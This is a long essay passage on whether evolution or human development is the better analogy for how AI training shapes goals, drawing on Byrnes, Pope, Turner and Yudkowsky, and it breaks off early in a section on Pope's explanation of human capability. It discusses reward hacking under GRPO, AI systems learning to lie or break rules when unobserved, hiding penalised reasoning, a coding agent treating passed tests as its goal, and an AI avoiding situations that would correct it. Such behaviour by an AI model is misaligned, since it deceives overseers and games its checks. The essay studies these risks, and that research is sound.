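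Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found that an evolution strategy with 30 randomly altered copies of the model per step was enough to improve language models with up to 8 billion weights. Most researchers had assumed that random changes to billions of weights would almost never help. One task was to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights on this task from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best of the standard gradient-based methods raised it to 55.1%.

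Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers, without checking that the answers were right. The gradient-based method GRPO, which makes a model's better-scoring answers to each question more likely, sometimes taught it to produce a few meaningless symbols. A penalty for straying from the original model prevented this. The evolution strategy needed no penalty. The researchers hypothesize that it rewards a group of slightly different networks together, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights gets little reward. The comparison covers one simple form of cheating in one model, but it is some evidence against the idea that mutation and selection are especially prone to produce systems that exploit how they are scored.

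In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) later trained a model on four tasks in turn, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but the evolution strategy had the drawback of changing the weights about 90 times as much, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. Most of this movement was a random walk in directions that hardly affected performance on the tasks. This resembles genetic drift, in which mutations that don't affect fitness spread by chance.

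The drift did some harm. On a broad test of knowledge, the model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. The evolution strategy did better on a test of following instructions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi and colleagues, 2026) had reported more serious forgetting, with changes to the weights about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this finding rests on one model, one task, one held-out test and a small training set, so the model may have overfitted. There may also be a benefit, since both that paper and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) report that evolution strategies help models solve a wider range of problems when they have several attempts at each.

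In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the two methods produced similar results on what training scored and different results on what it did not score. Training can also leave a system's goals open, as in the maze with red doors. The choice of method might therefore influence which goal a network ends up with, although these experiments measured knowledge and skills, not goals.

An evolution strategy still differs from natural selection because it adds noise directly to the weights of the network that acts, while natural selection changes a genome that guides the development of a brain.

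### Genomes, brains and weights

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible pairs, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome would fit in 775 megabytes. The human brain has on the order of $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between its cells. If each stored a single bit, they would hold 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times as much as the genome. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to how much the brain stores, since $10^{14}$ connections in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. But a genome clearly cannot list an adult's memories and opinions one by one.

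Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it sets every one of a model's weights directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times the size of the human genome. Some other models have trillions of weights.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | A genome of about 775 megabytes | All the weights, such as 810 gigabytes in Llama 3.1 405B |
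| What then acts | A brain that the genome builds and experience shapes | A network with those same weights |
| Feedback | Which individuals leave descendants | A slope for every weight at every update |
| Who chooses the conditions | Nobody | The developers, at least during training |

Selection also receives far less feedback than gradient descent. If each couple has eight children and two of them live to have families, one child in four is selected, which gives at most two bits of information per child, and much of that is luck. Sexual reproduction helps, because mixing genes lets selection act on many differences in parallel. But when a woman dies of a fever, her relatives' genomes contain no record of which of her decisions exposed her to it. If a language model predicts "Lyon" where the text has "Paris", gradient descent calculates how each of the model's billions of weights contributed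 to that mistake. These calculations overlap heavily, but they still give much more specific information than a death does.

The missing detail can matter a lot in evolution strategies. If each of 30 noisy copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, they will all fail in 97% of rounds, and the program will have nothing to select. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this difficulty for rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, and finds that training stalls when too few copies differ in their scores. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576 copies, and found that learning language this way requires large populations. Thirty copies are enough only if the model has already learned a great deal through gradient descent.

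Critics conclude from these differences that evolution never trained human minds and only set *hyperparameters* for them, which are the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. On this view, the genome supplies settings such as the sizes of brain regions and experience determines the rest, so selection had only weak control over what people came to want. By contrast, a developer who notices that a chatbot has lied can penalise that lie and change the weights that produced it.

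This is a strong objection to treating fitness as the counterpart of a loss function, but it can exaggerate how much control a developer has. Penalising the lies that people notice may still produce a system that lies whenever nobody can check. Developers also often train a second network, known as a reward model, to predict human ratings, and then use its predictions to reward the chatbot. The reward model is an intermediate layer, rather like reward circuitry, and it can be wrong about what people would have wanted.

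### The programmers' code as the genome

Byrnes made a fuller case against the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He took the comparison as a forecast that people would build artificial general intelligence by a process with three features. First, an outer algorithm such as gradient descent searches for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so the programmers may not know what kind of method the inner one uses. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent even when the outer one is switched off. Humans have this third feature, since a person can work out the answer to a hard question without any further evolution.

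Byrnes thought developers might well build a system with two of these features, but not with all three. He preferred a version of the development comparison in which the genome corresponds to the programmers' code and engineers take the place of evolution.

Byrnes points out that people who wanted machines with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics and built prototypes, rather than breeding flying machines for thousands of generations. People also invented every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks this is because automated search suits programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, follow fairly simple principles and can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If a new learning algorithm had to acquire common sense from scratch in each trial, a trial might take months. The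 whole search would then collect perhaps a few dozen bits of information, which is enough to adjust some settings but not to invent the algorithm.

His last reason is speed. If the programmers didn't foresee that a network would need to sort a list, training may find a way to sort by multiplying matrices, which is most of what networks do, but this will be far slower than an ordinary sorting program. A team that understands what its system needs can write the efficient version, so it should beat a team that leaves everything to search.

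Much of this has held up. People designed the architectures and training methods behind current language models, but nobody wrote the part that answers a question about contract law. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers write readable code for growing an AI, while the AI itself consists of numbers that hardly anyone examines. Training differs from natural selection in that engineers know what reward they wrote, but they still have to find out what the network learned from it.

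Byrnes expected very difficult inner misalignment problems on either path, and said he had no idea which would make it easier to build a safe system.

### Differences that could make AI harder

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that some of the differences between gradient descent and natural selection are reasons for concern, although critics usually cite them as reasons for optimism. Human ancestors had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe, and a small genome could not hold a complete guide to lying. Making people care about honesty was a simple way to make them seem honest. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it relies less on that shortcut. It could produce a system that behaves honestly in all the usual situations without caring about honesty in general.

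Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that predicting text is a very different task from living in a band of hunter-gatherers who remember who cheated them. A model can learn to predict how drunk people talk without getting drunk, they say, and it can likewise learn what people think of betrayal without minding it.

The limited room in the genome may have made people better than the rest of the argument would suggest. But extra room in a network does not by itself create a dishonest pattern, and what reviewers can detect matters more. Suppose a company's reviewers catch every lie about prices and no lies about delivery dates. If false promises of early delivery please customers, training will reward those lies, and the network has plenty of room for a rule that separates the two topics. If lies about delivery never earn a reward, training does not favor adding the exception. The extra room could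 also hold a detailed version of what the company wants.

In Zack M. Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, two characters argue about whether such differences matter. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues from human evolution as the only known case, much as Yudkowsky does in *AGI Ruin*. He grants that gradient descent is different but says this doesn't affect his conclusion that a trained mind need not want what its training rewarded. Simplicia, the optimist, agrees with that conclusion but says developers can sometimes get what they train for. For example, networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, have learned a method for it, as researchers confirmed by looking inside them.

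Simplicia thinks human desires are such a jumble because selection gave sparse rewards. The only feedback was which genes spread, so the outcome depended on many accidents of ancestral life. Developers, by contrast, can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want and choose the situations in fine detail. She also cites a common explanation that neural networks work on new inputs because they are biased towards simple functions. This partly answers the worry about a network's spare capacity.

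Doomimir replies that arithmetic is a special case, and that success there depends on the particular task, the search method and the new inputs. He asks Simplicia to suppose that a good future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right. A random guess would succeed about once in $10^{30}$ tries, and a method that reliably got ten of the bits right would still almost always fail. Simplicia doubts that the target is so small. She suggests that a lost Shakespeare play reconstructed with a few wrong lines might keep most of its value.

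Davis leaves the argument there. Dense feedback makes a near miss more likely than evolution's record suggests, but comparing training methods can't settle whether a near miss is good enough. That depends on how much power the system has and what it got wrong. Simplicia's case is strongest for behaviour that developers can demonstrate or check. When they can judge only the final result of a long task, their feedback starts to look sparse again.

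### Does current training restore a second level?

In 2021 Byrnes described one kind of AI for which the evolution comparison might work. Gradient descent would produce a network that already knows a great deal and can keep building new knowledge while its weights stay fixed. He saw part of this in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, but doubted that it would go much further. One reason was that a network that already knows a biology textbook from training has no need to learn from it afterward. Another was that developers would have to solve the learning problem twice, once in gradient descent and again inside the network.

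Language models have since moved some way in this direction. A capable model can start to write programs in an invented programming language when its manual is in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. On one reading, training then corresponds to natural selection and learning from the prompt corresponds to lifetime learning, which makes this a two-level optimization with gradient descent on the outer level.

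Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning makes gradient descent more like natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B performs at most about 500 operations in sequence for each word or part of a word it produces. A model can go well beyond that limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. It may try several approaches to a problem, detect errors and change its plan before it answers. Developers often reward only the final answer, so a lot of computation takes place between one score and the next, just as an animal learns a lot between its birth and its success or failure in reproducing.

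Three differences remain. A newborn's brain has almost everything to learn, whereas a model begins each chain of reasoning with concepts from its earlier training, including concepts of what people want. When a chain ends in a right answer, training also makes the steps in that chain more likely, but nothing a wolf learned about hunting elk goes into her cubs' genes. And developers can read a chain and score its contents as well as its result, while natural selection could not act directly on the contents of an animal's thoughts.

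Developers may not be able to rely on that last advantage. Penalising bad reasoning could teach a model to hide it, and future systems may reason in internal numbers rather than words because ordinary language is inefficient for some problems. If either happens, developers will again be able to score only the results.

How much the second level matters depends on where a system's goals come from. Suppose the model that writes software for a hospital comes, over a week's work, to treat passing the tests as the point of the job. If it formed that aim during the week, from notes and results in its prompt, then its weights influenced the aim only indirectly, as a genome influences what an adult cares about, and the comparison with evolution would fit fairly well. If gradient descent had already put a liking for passed tests into the weights, the more direct comparison would be better.

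Byrnes instead expected developers to keep the outer algorithm running while the system is in use. The brain works this way, since a morning spent puzzling over a problem changes it slightly. Such a system would have no separate training stage to compare with natural selection, and the closest human counterpart to its training would be the learning a person does in a single lifetime.

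## Human development as the closer comparison

Pope made the fullest case for the development comparison in 2022. His starting point is that selection could influence what a particular woman cares about only through her learning system and her reward circuitry. If we knew those two parts of her brain completely, and everything that had ever happened to her, the history of her species would tell us nothing more about her values. Statisticians would say that these nearer causes *screen off* the more distant one:

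$$P(V \mid L, R, E, H) = P(V \mid L, R, E)$$

Here $V$ stands for her values, $L$ for her learning system, $R$ for her reward circuitry, $E$ for the environment she has lived in and $H$ for the evolutionary history of humans. Once we know $L$, $R$ and $E$, also knowing $H$ does not change the probability that she has any particular set of values.

Inheritance still matters on this view, since genes build both $L$ and $R$. Evolutionary history also remains useful, because nobody currently knows $R$ in detail. For example, a biologist can guess from our ancestors' diet that babies will enjoy sweet tastes. An AI developer needs such guesses less, because her company has the reward function and can run it on any example.

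Pope also thinks that lifetimes are better evidence than evolution. Lifetime learning and gradient descent both change the network that does the thinking, and both networks are far larger than a genome. Humans evolved once, but billions of people have grown up, each with a slightly different brain and upbringing. Psychologists can watch a child acquire a new taste and repeat the observation under different conditions, but nobody can go back and measure what selection favoured a hundred thousand years ago. Selection also had almost no chance of making people value fitness, because our ancestors lacked the concept.

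Pope put rough weights on the evidence about how a trained mind's values relate to its training objective. He gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to human evolution, and 36% to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology, politics and machine learning results. He said he had not considered these numbers very deeply. He later added a note that he had learned more about deep learning and had moved quite a lot of weight towards current machine learning results. So he came to treat human development as a temporary substitute for evidence that researchers could get directly from AI systems.

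The billions of people are also worth less than they seem, because they all belong to one species. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that $n$ similar ones are worth, if $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between people is only 0.1, eight billion people amount to about 10 independent cases. The 0.1 is an invented number, but any peculiarity that human brains share has this effect, and a larger population wouldn't remove it. Pope grants that human learners are a tiny sample of possible minds, but replies that human evolution is a single case, which is an even smaller sample and so weaker evidence.

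### Ice cream as two training runs

*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) applies this thinking to ice cream, Yudkowsky's favourite example. When a child eats ice cream, her inborn reward circuitry responds to the sugar, fat and salt, and she becomes more likely to look for it again. Shops sell ice cream because it has this effect on customers.

In the evolution comparison, a single system trained in the ancestral environment and then behaved oddly in a city. Pope objects that no such system exists. The girl was born having learned almost nothing, and her ancestors' learned tastes for gazelle and honey died with them. She and an ancestral hunter came from two separate training runs, which used much the same training code on different data.

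Two systems that learned from different data will usually differ from each other more than a single trained system changes when its circumstances do. Developers mostly want to know how one finished system will behave somewhere new. Pope thinks they will be too pessimistic if they judge this by the difference between the hunter and the girl.

A closer human parallel would be a hunter who moves to Chicago as an adult. The foods he looks for in a supermarket, before he has tasted anything unfamiliar, show how his existing tastes carry over. Once he tries ice cream, his reward circuitry is training him again.

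The contraceptive pill comes close to a real experiment of this kind. Many women who took it in the early 1960s were already adults with settled wishes when it went on sale. They used it largely to get what they already wanted, such as a smaller family or a later one, as a friend who knew them well could have predicted. This favours Pope's view that values carry over. But the women had fewer children than they otherwise would have, so predicting their values would have been little help to a designer whose target was the number of children.

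Pope's lesson from ice cream is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He adds that this may be hard, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. One person who debated this with him accepted that a creature doing what it gets rewarded for is not inner misalignment, but called it outer misalignment. That person expected developers to make the same mistake, because they will choose rewards that are easy to set up over correct ones.

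The sugar reward caused trouble because it kept operating after conditions had changed, with nobody to revise it. An AI whose weights stay fixed after release can't acquire a new preference in this way, though it may apply its existing ones badly. An AI that keeps learning from its customers' ratings could acquire one if customers in a new market gave high ratings to something harmful.

### How a reward might become a value

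Pope and Turner proposed their own account of human values, shard theory, in 2022. AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast that interviewed Pope, introduces it as focusing on what AI training and human lifetime learning have in common. A *shard* is an influence on someone's decisions that past rewards created and that particular situations activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of friendship. A man tells a joke, his friend smiles, and the smile triggers the man's reward circuitry. His brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet his friend or to tell the joke. After many such occasions, he has a shard that makes him consider his friend's company when he plans a weekend but has little influence on how he does his taxes.

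Another of Pope and Turner's examples is a baby who likes juice, and we can follow it with numbers. *Temporal-difference learning* is a method that computer scientists use to train game-playing programs. It gives each situation $s$ a value $V(s)$, an estimate of the reward to come, and corrects that value whenever the next situation $s'$ turns out better or worse than expected:

$$V(s) \to V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

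Here $r$ is the reward received on the way to the next situation and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the baby sees a juice pouch, then holds it, then drinks and receives a reward of 1. All the values start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| | Value of seeing the pouch | Value of holding the pouch |
|---|---|---|
| After the first drink | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the second | 0.25 | 0.75 |
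| After the third | 0.50 | 0.875 |

The value spreads backwards from the juice to the things that reliably come before it. By the third drink the sight of the pouch excites the baby, who will reach for it and eventually search the kitchen for it. The baby never needs an idea of reward. According to Asterisk, some dopamine neurons respond very much like the quantity in square brackets, which is why many neuroscientists take seriously the idea that animals learn this way.

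The table is compatible with two forecasts. Turner and Pope emphasise that the baby wants pouches, which might lead someone to expect rewarded creatures to care about things in the world. But the numbers also become more accurate estimates of reward. If someone replaces the juice with water, the same formula will gradually reduce the pouch's value back to zero. Byrnes worries about this convergence on reward.

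*Shard Theory*, a review of how well shard theory fits humans, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning such as conditioning. It also finds that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local than the theory suggests. A man might read a book about slaughterhouses, decide that eating meat is wrong, and within a year feel disgust at a smell he used to love. An abstract belief would have changed his response to many foods at once, without a bad experience with any particular meal.

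Researchers also disagree about how much of the brain starts out blank. Shard theory assumes that most brain circuits learn from scratch, as a network with random weights does, and Byrnes assumes much the same about the cortex. According to his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins would probably agree, but most evolutionary psychologists probably would not, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think that evolution supplied the mind with many specialised modules. If they are right, evolution directly specified more of human psychology than Pope allows, and a child's rewards explain less of what she comes to value.

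One critic of the reward account made a milder version of this objection. He accepted that people learn from reward but doubted that such learning explains, for example, the details of how people want their children to succeed or how they fear death. Human brains do much besides learn from reward, so he thought that people not pursuing reward was weak evidence about AI systems trained purely for high reward.

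### Inborn drives and learned ideas

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part, and he then has to explain how the steering part, which is inborn, can respond to ideas a person has learned. For example, a young researcher feels ashamed when she makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires. The unpleasant feeling comes largely from her hypothalamus and brainstem, which have no concept of a scientist and could not have inherited one.

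Byrnes proposes that the learning part of the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering part, such as goosebumps, tears or flight from a predator. For example, a baby may laugh when somebody tickles her because her inborn circuitry detects mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation. A predictor learns which of her thoughts usually precede laughter. As her ideas grow more abstract, the predictor starts responding to peekaboo, then to practical jokes, then to a funny remark at a funeral. It can trigger the inborn reaction, and she learns from that reaction which kinds of things to find funny.

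Asterisk describes animal findings that fit this. Researchers have located circuits for laughter in rats by tickling them. Young songbirds learn by comparing their own notes with a memory of an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches. These error signals die down when the bird sings to a potential mate. So its reward depends on a learned memory as well as an inborn rule. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre. These findings don't show that human shame works as Byrnes proposes.

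*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the theory to explain compassion. Byrnes imagines a button that would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and give his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever know, and the aliens live too far away to ever affect him. He says he would refuse to press it because the thought of their suffering is itself immediately unpleasant, like stubbing a toe.

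This needs explaining because the aliens have no human faces or voices. Byrnes thinks the brainstem detects other people by crude signs such as faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. While those signs are present, a predictor learns which thoughts go with the presence of a person. When they are absent, it stops learning but keeps responding. A boy therefore learns compassion from the people around him, and he doesn't unlearn it when he thinks about people on the other side of the world, even though nothing bad happens to him if he ignores them.

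Byrnes contrasts this with what he calls *behaviourist* rewards, which depend only on visible actions and their visible results. Suppose a company penalises its AI whenever a reviewer catches it breaking a rule. When the AI gains by breaking a rule unnoticed, training strengthens whatever led it to do so. The AI has no equivalent of the unpleasant thought to counteract this, so it gradually learns to break rules without getting caught.

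### Do people seek reward itself?

Pope and Turner both say that people are misaligned with their own reward circuitry, and they consider this moderately good news. Pope imagines a button that would maximally activate someone's reward circuitry but also kill a member of their family. He expects that most people would not press it, because they would judge the idea by their current values, which include keeping that relative alive. If people can keep caring about their relatives even when abandoning them would bring more reward, an AI might keep caring about what its developers taught it.

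Pope's example is a thought experiment, and people's answers to such questions can be unreliable. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard told volunteers to suppose that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and asked whether they would like to leave it. When he said nothing about what their real life was like, 46% chose to stay. Some people who refuse a pleasure machine may therefore be more attached to the life they know than to reality. This doesn't undermine the example, because a woman who refuses the button out of attachment to her present life is still turning down reward.

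A commenter also objected that evolution built the reward circuitry to produce useful behaviour, not for people to maximise, so it is odd to call people misaligned with it for not maximising it. Turner replied that the brain does contain something that grades and reinforces behaviour, and that a person can come to want something other than high grades. They agreed about what people do, but not about whether "misaligned" is a good word for it.

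Turner also cites people blind from birth. They never receive the rewards that depend on seeing a smile or a face, yet as far as he can tell they care about others as much as anyone else. He takes this to show that human values can persist despite a considerable change to the reward function.

Research on blind children partly supports him. *Are There "Autistic-like" Features in Congenitally Blind Children?* (Brown, Hobson and colleagues, 1997) reports on 24 children aged three to nine who had been blind from birth, ten of whom met the diagnostic criteria for autism then in use. *Reversible Autism among Congenitally Blind Children?* (Hobson and Lee, 2010) reports on nine blind children who had met the criteria about eight years earlier, only one of whom still did. Autism affects communication and social interaction and does not mean that someone cares less about others, so these studies don't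 measure compassion. They do suggest that being born blind can disturb early social development and that most children find another way to develop socially.

This is what we would expect on Byrnes's account, because the brainstem also detects people by voice and touch. Blindness removes one input to a social drive but leaves the drive in place. A better test of Turner's claim would be a child with normal senses who lacked the drive. People with psychopathy, perhaps one adult in a hundred, feel little compassion or guilt, and many of them grew up in ordinary homes. Nobody fully understands the causes, but if a weak social drive is one of them, human values are more vulnerable to losing the right reward than to losing a sense.

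### When reward becomes available directly

The strongest evidence against Turner and Pope comes from animals and people who could stimulate their own brains. For *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain* (1954), James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of 15 rats. Each rat then spent several hours in a box with a lever that sent a weak current through its electrode. Results depended on where the electrode was. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent between 75% and 92% of their time pressing the lever. The most active pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the researchers switched off the current, these rats soon mostly stopped.

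Aryeh Routtenberg and Janice Lindy (1965) gave rats only one hour a day to eat, during which they could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation so persistently that they starved themselves.

*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she turned the stimulator up. At the worst times she used it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back.

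This was one patient with severe pain, so we can't infer from her case how most people would behave. Addiction has been studied in far more people. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from interviews with tens of thousands of American adults that about 68% of nicotine users eventually become dependent, compared with 23% of alcohol users, 21% of cocaine users and 9% of cannabis users. So not everyone who tries a drug becomes dependent on it, even when the drug acts strongly on reward circuitry.

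Circumstances matter as well. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers who came home from Vietnam in 1971. About a fifth reported having been addicted to narcotics there, but only about 12% of those men relapsed in the next three years. The drug had not permanently replaced the other things they wanted, and at home they had a chance to pursue those things instead.

The refusals and the compulsions are consistent if people choose according to their current values and reward changes those values. A woman who has never pressed Pope's button judges it by her love for her brother. If she somehow pressed it a hundred times, her values might be different. Portenoy's patient seems to have been between these two states, since she craved the stimulator but also wanted someone to take it away. So Pope and Turner are right that creatures shaped by reward need not aim at reward, but the evidence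 gives much less support to the hope that their values would survive direct access to it.

Unlike rats, people can sometimes foresee that an experience would give them a desire they don't want, and avoid it. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, and points out that an AI could do the same. An AI that cared about its users might avoid situations that would teach it to exploit them, but an AI with bad goals might also avoid situations that would correct it.

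A critic doubted that an AI could protect itself by avoiding certain experiences, as people do when they avoid cigarettes. Cigarettes are easy to avoid because smoking is separate from the rest of life. But if an AI's reward comes from human ratings, it can do slightly better on almost every task by working out what the rater will like. To avoid learning this, it would have to avoid nearly all of its training. The objection is a good one where ratings differ slightly from the quality of the work in almost every case, but it has less force where they differ only in rare situations that the AI can predict.

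### What the designer of humans would have thought

Pope expects an AI's values to have a lot in common with whatever earned it reward, even after it becomes much more capable. He thinks a dog lover given enormous power over the future would be very unlikely to abolish dogs, though he admits that some people would ruin themselves by making reckless changes to their own minds.

Byrnes uses the same comparison but makes a more pessimistic forecast. He imagines that a designer called Ev created humans about 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a sensible reward function. Injuries hurt, so that people would protect their bodies. Sugar tasted good, but less so on a full stomach, and exploring was fun. Ev tested her humans on the savannah, corrected a few faults, and left them alone.

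Today Ev would find people who won't walk under ladders, people who care where Jupiter is in the sky, and people who explore imaginary countries on a screen. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. We can explain each of these behaviors from the reward function after the fact, but Ev could hardly have foreseen them in any detail, even though she designed the drives and the learning algorithm.

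Pope and Byrnes address different steps of the same process, in which a designer writes a reward function to serve an intention and training turns the rewards into values. Pope argues that rewards predict values fairly well. Byrnes asks how well those values will serve the original intention after people, or AI systems, have transformed their surroundings. Both could be right. For example, an observer today might predict from the taste for sugar that a child will like ice cream, but this would still surprise Ev, who had only ever seen honey and fruit.

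Pope and Byrnes also disagree about how far a developer resembles Ev. Pope points out that developers can correct a reward that went to the wrong behaviour and give extra training when a model shows a bad tendency, while evolution could do neither during a person's childhood. Byrnes replies that the comparison is with a later stage. He thinks that AI systems will eventually act for long periods and invent new technology without detailed human knowledge or approval, and that their developers will then be in Ev's position.

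The 2026 version of Byrnes's series focuses on the code such a developer would have to write. He expects future AI to combine a learning algorithm like the brain's with a reward function written into its source code. Programmers can write any reward function they like, but nobody knows which one would make the AI care whether people live or die. He calls this an open technical problem, and the revised conclusion makes the design of reward functions a research priority.

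Byrnes limits this forecast to what he calls brain-like AI, which does not yet exist. He thinks today's language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text rather than by learning from reward as people do, and that this may be why they often follow instructions in a common-sense way. He expects that advantage to disappear in systems that work things out far beyond what humans have written. Pope's argument is about systems trained roughly as current ones are, so a reader could accept Pope's optimism about present methods and still share Byrnes's worry about their successors.

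### Social drives and a second attempt

The development comparison is reassuring partly because most children grow up to be fairly decent. Much of that may come from social drives that evolution put into their reward circuitry, and an AI has no such drives by default. Byrnes illustrates the point with MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and other games from reward. If its reward were always zero, it would behave randomly forever and would not start fighting for justice. He thinks compassion, like hunger, has to come from the reward function, and that in humans it comes from small groups of cells in the hypothalamus.

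The debate under *My Objections* includes an older version of this objection, which Yudkowsky called the detached lever fallacy. A parent's kindness works on a child because the child has an inborn strategy for learning values from the people who raise her. Without that strategy, kindness is like a lever taken off one machine and bolted to another, where it does nothing. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months and tried to treat the two alike. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests, but because her brain was different from a child's, the same home did not teach her to talk or make her human.

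The objection means that a developer can't assume praise will affect a network the way it affects a four-year-old. It doesn't show that training an AI on good behaviour will fail, since gradient descent is also a learning strategy and can be influenced in its own ways. Such training might still go wrong. Byrnes is fairly sure that an AI would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learned "don't be misleading", because people directly show their annoyance when they notice they've been misled.

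A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suspects that Byrnes overestimates the role of inborn drives. He thinks people absorb much of their morality from culture, through language and reasoning, and that language models absorb some of it from text. He points out that these models can already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions they acquired in training. If he is right, an AI without a hypothalamus could still learn a fair part of what children learn. That would not settle whether the AI cared about those ideas or could only describe them.

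A critic of Turner and Pope argued that even if developers copied the whole process behind human values, including social drives and something like a childhood, the result could still be bad for us. Human values came from a process that was not aiming at them, so repeating it need not produce them again. He said that a gun that has fired one bullet can fire another, but he wouldn't expect the second to hit the first. Many sets of values might do equally well under the same conditions but conflict violently over how to use great power. Small early differences would also grow, because creatures shape the environment in which their children learn. And if the copied drives made AI systems care about their own kind, as ours do, they might at best keep people as pets.

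Turner answered that he and Pope wanted to find out which parts of human value formation matter and build those parts on purpose, not rerun evolution and hope for a good result. He also thought the process less fragile than his critic did. According to shard theory, a person's values are a set of fairly simple influences that interact through a kind of bargaining, so changing the strength of one need not ruin the whole set. He imagined a version of the critic who had grown up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. He thought the critic and this other version would mostly get on well, and could agree to leave one part of the galaxy to rabbits and another to spiders.

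The example of the spiders changes one taste and keeps everything that makes a bargain possible, including a sense of fairness and some regard for the other party. It shows that values could tolerate a change in what people like. It doesn't address the critic's worry, which was about a second run in which regard for others came out differently.

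## What the rise of culture shows about values when capability jumps

Yudkowsky uses human history to argue that an AI could behave for a long time as if it shared its designers' goals and then quite suddenly stop. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin* he describes a human "takeoff" that lasted about 50,000 years. When farming began, roughly 40,000 years in, people's behaviour still fitted what selection favoured. Contraception and many other technologies came later, "in one very fast burst". People also began to reflect more on themselves and to take more of their values from culture. Many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with what selection favoured therefore disappeared at about the same time.

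He expects something similar in AI. If a system's abilities grow quickly, several methods that kept it well behaved could fail together, and earlier tests would have given little warning.

### How late and how fast

If we squeeze the 50,000 years into a single day, farming starts at about 7:12 in the evening. Birth rates across much of Europe begin their long fall in the late nineteenth century, at about four minutes to midnight, and the contraceptive pill goes on sale two minutes later. Anyone who counted children before birth rates fell would probably have reported that humans were doing what selection favoured.

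The inspector could have found some warnings. Some parents killed newborns they could not raise, and some religious communities gave up having children. One critic of Pope points out that this limited the communities' size. These communities had little effect on total population, so someone looking only at averages would have missed this warning.

An inspector who asked people what they wanted would have learned much more than one who only watched what they did. Nobody 50,000 years ago had fitness as an aim, and hardly anybody does now. This mattered more later, when people gained new ways to get what they already wanted. So the history is stronger evidence that tests of behaviour alone can mislead than that a mind's goals change when it becomes more capable.

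Yudkowsky calls the burst fast relative to natural selection. A century and a half is only about six generations, whereas gradient descent can update a network many thousands of times in a single training run. For the same thing to happen to an AI, its abilities would have to grow enormously while training had little chance to adjust its goals. Whether that is likely depends on why it happened to humans.

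### Pope's explanation

Pope argued in April 2023 that human capability jumped because of circumstances that AI developers have no reason to recreate. Almost everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, whereas people pass some of it on by teaching. A girl whose grandmother taught her which roots are poisonous can spend her time learning something new.

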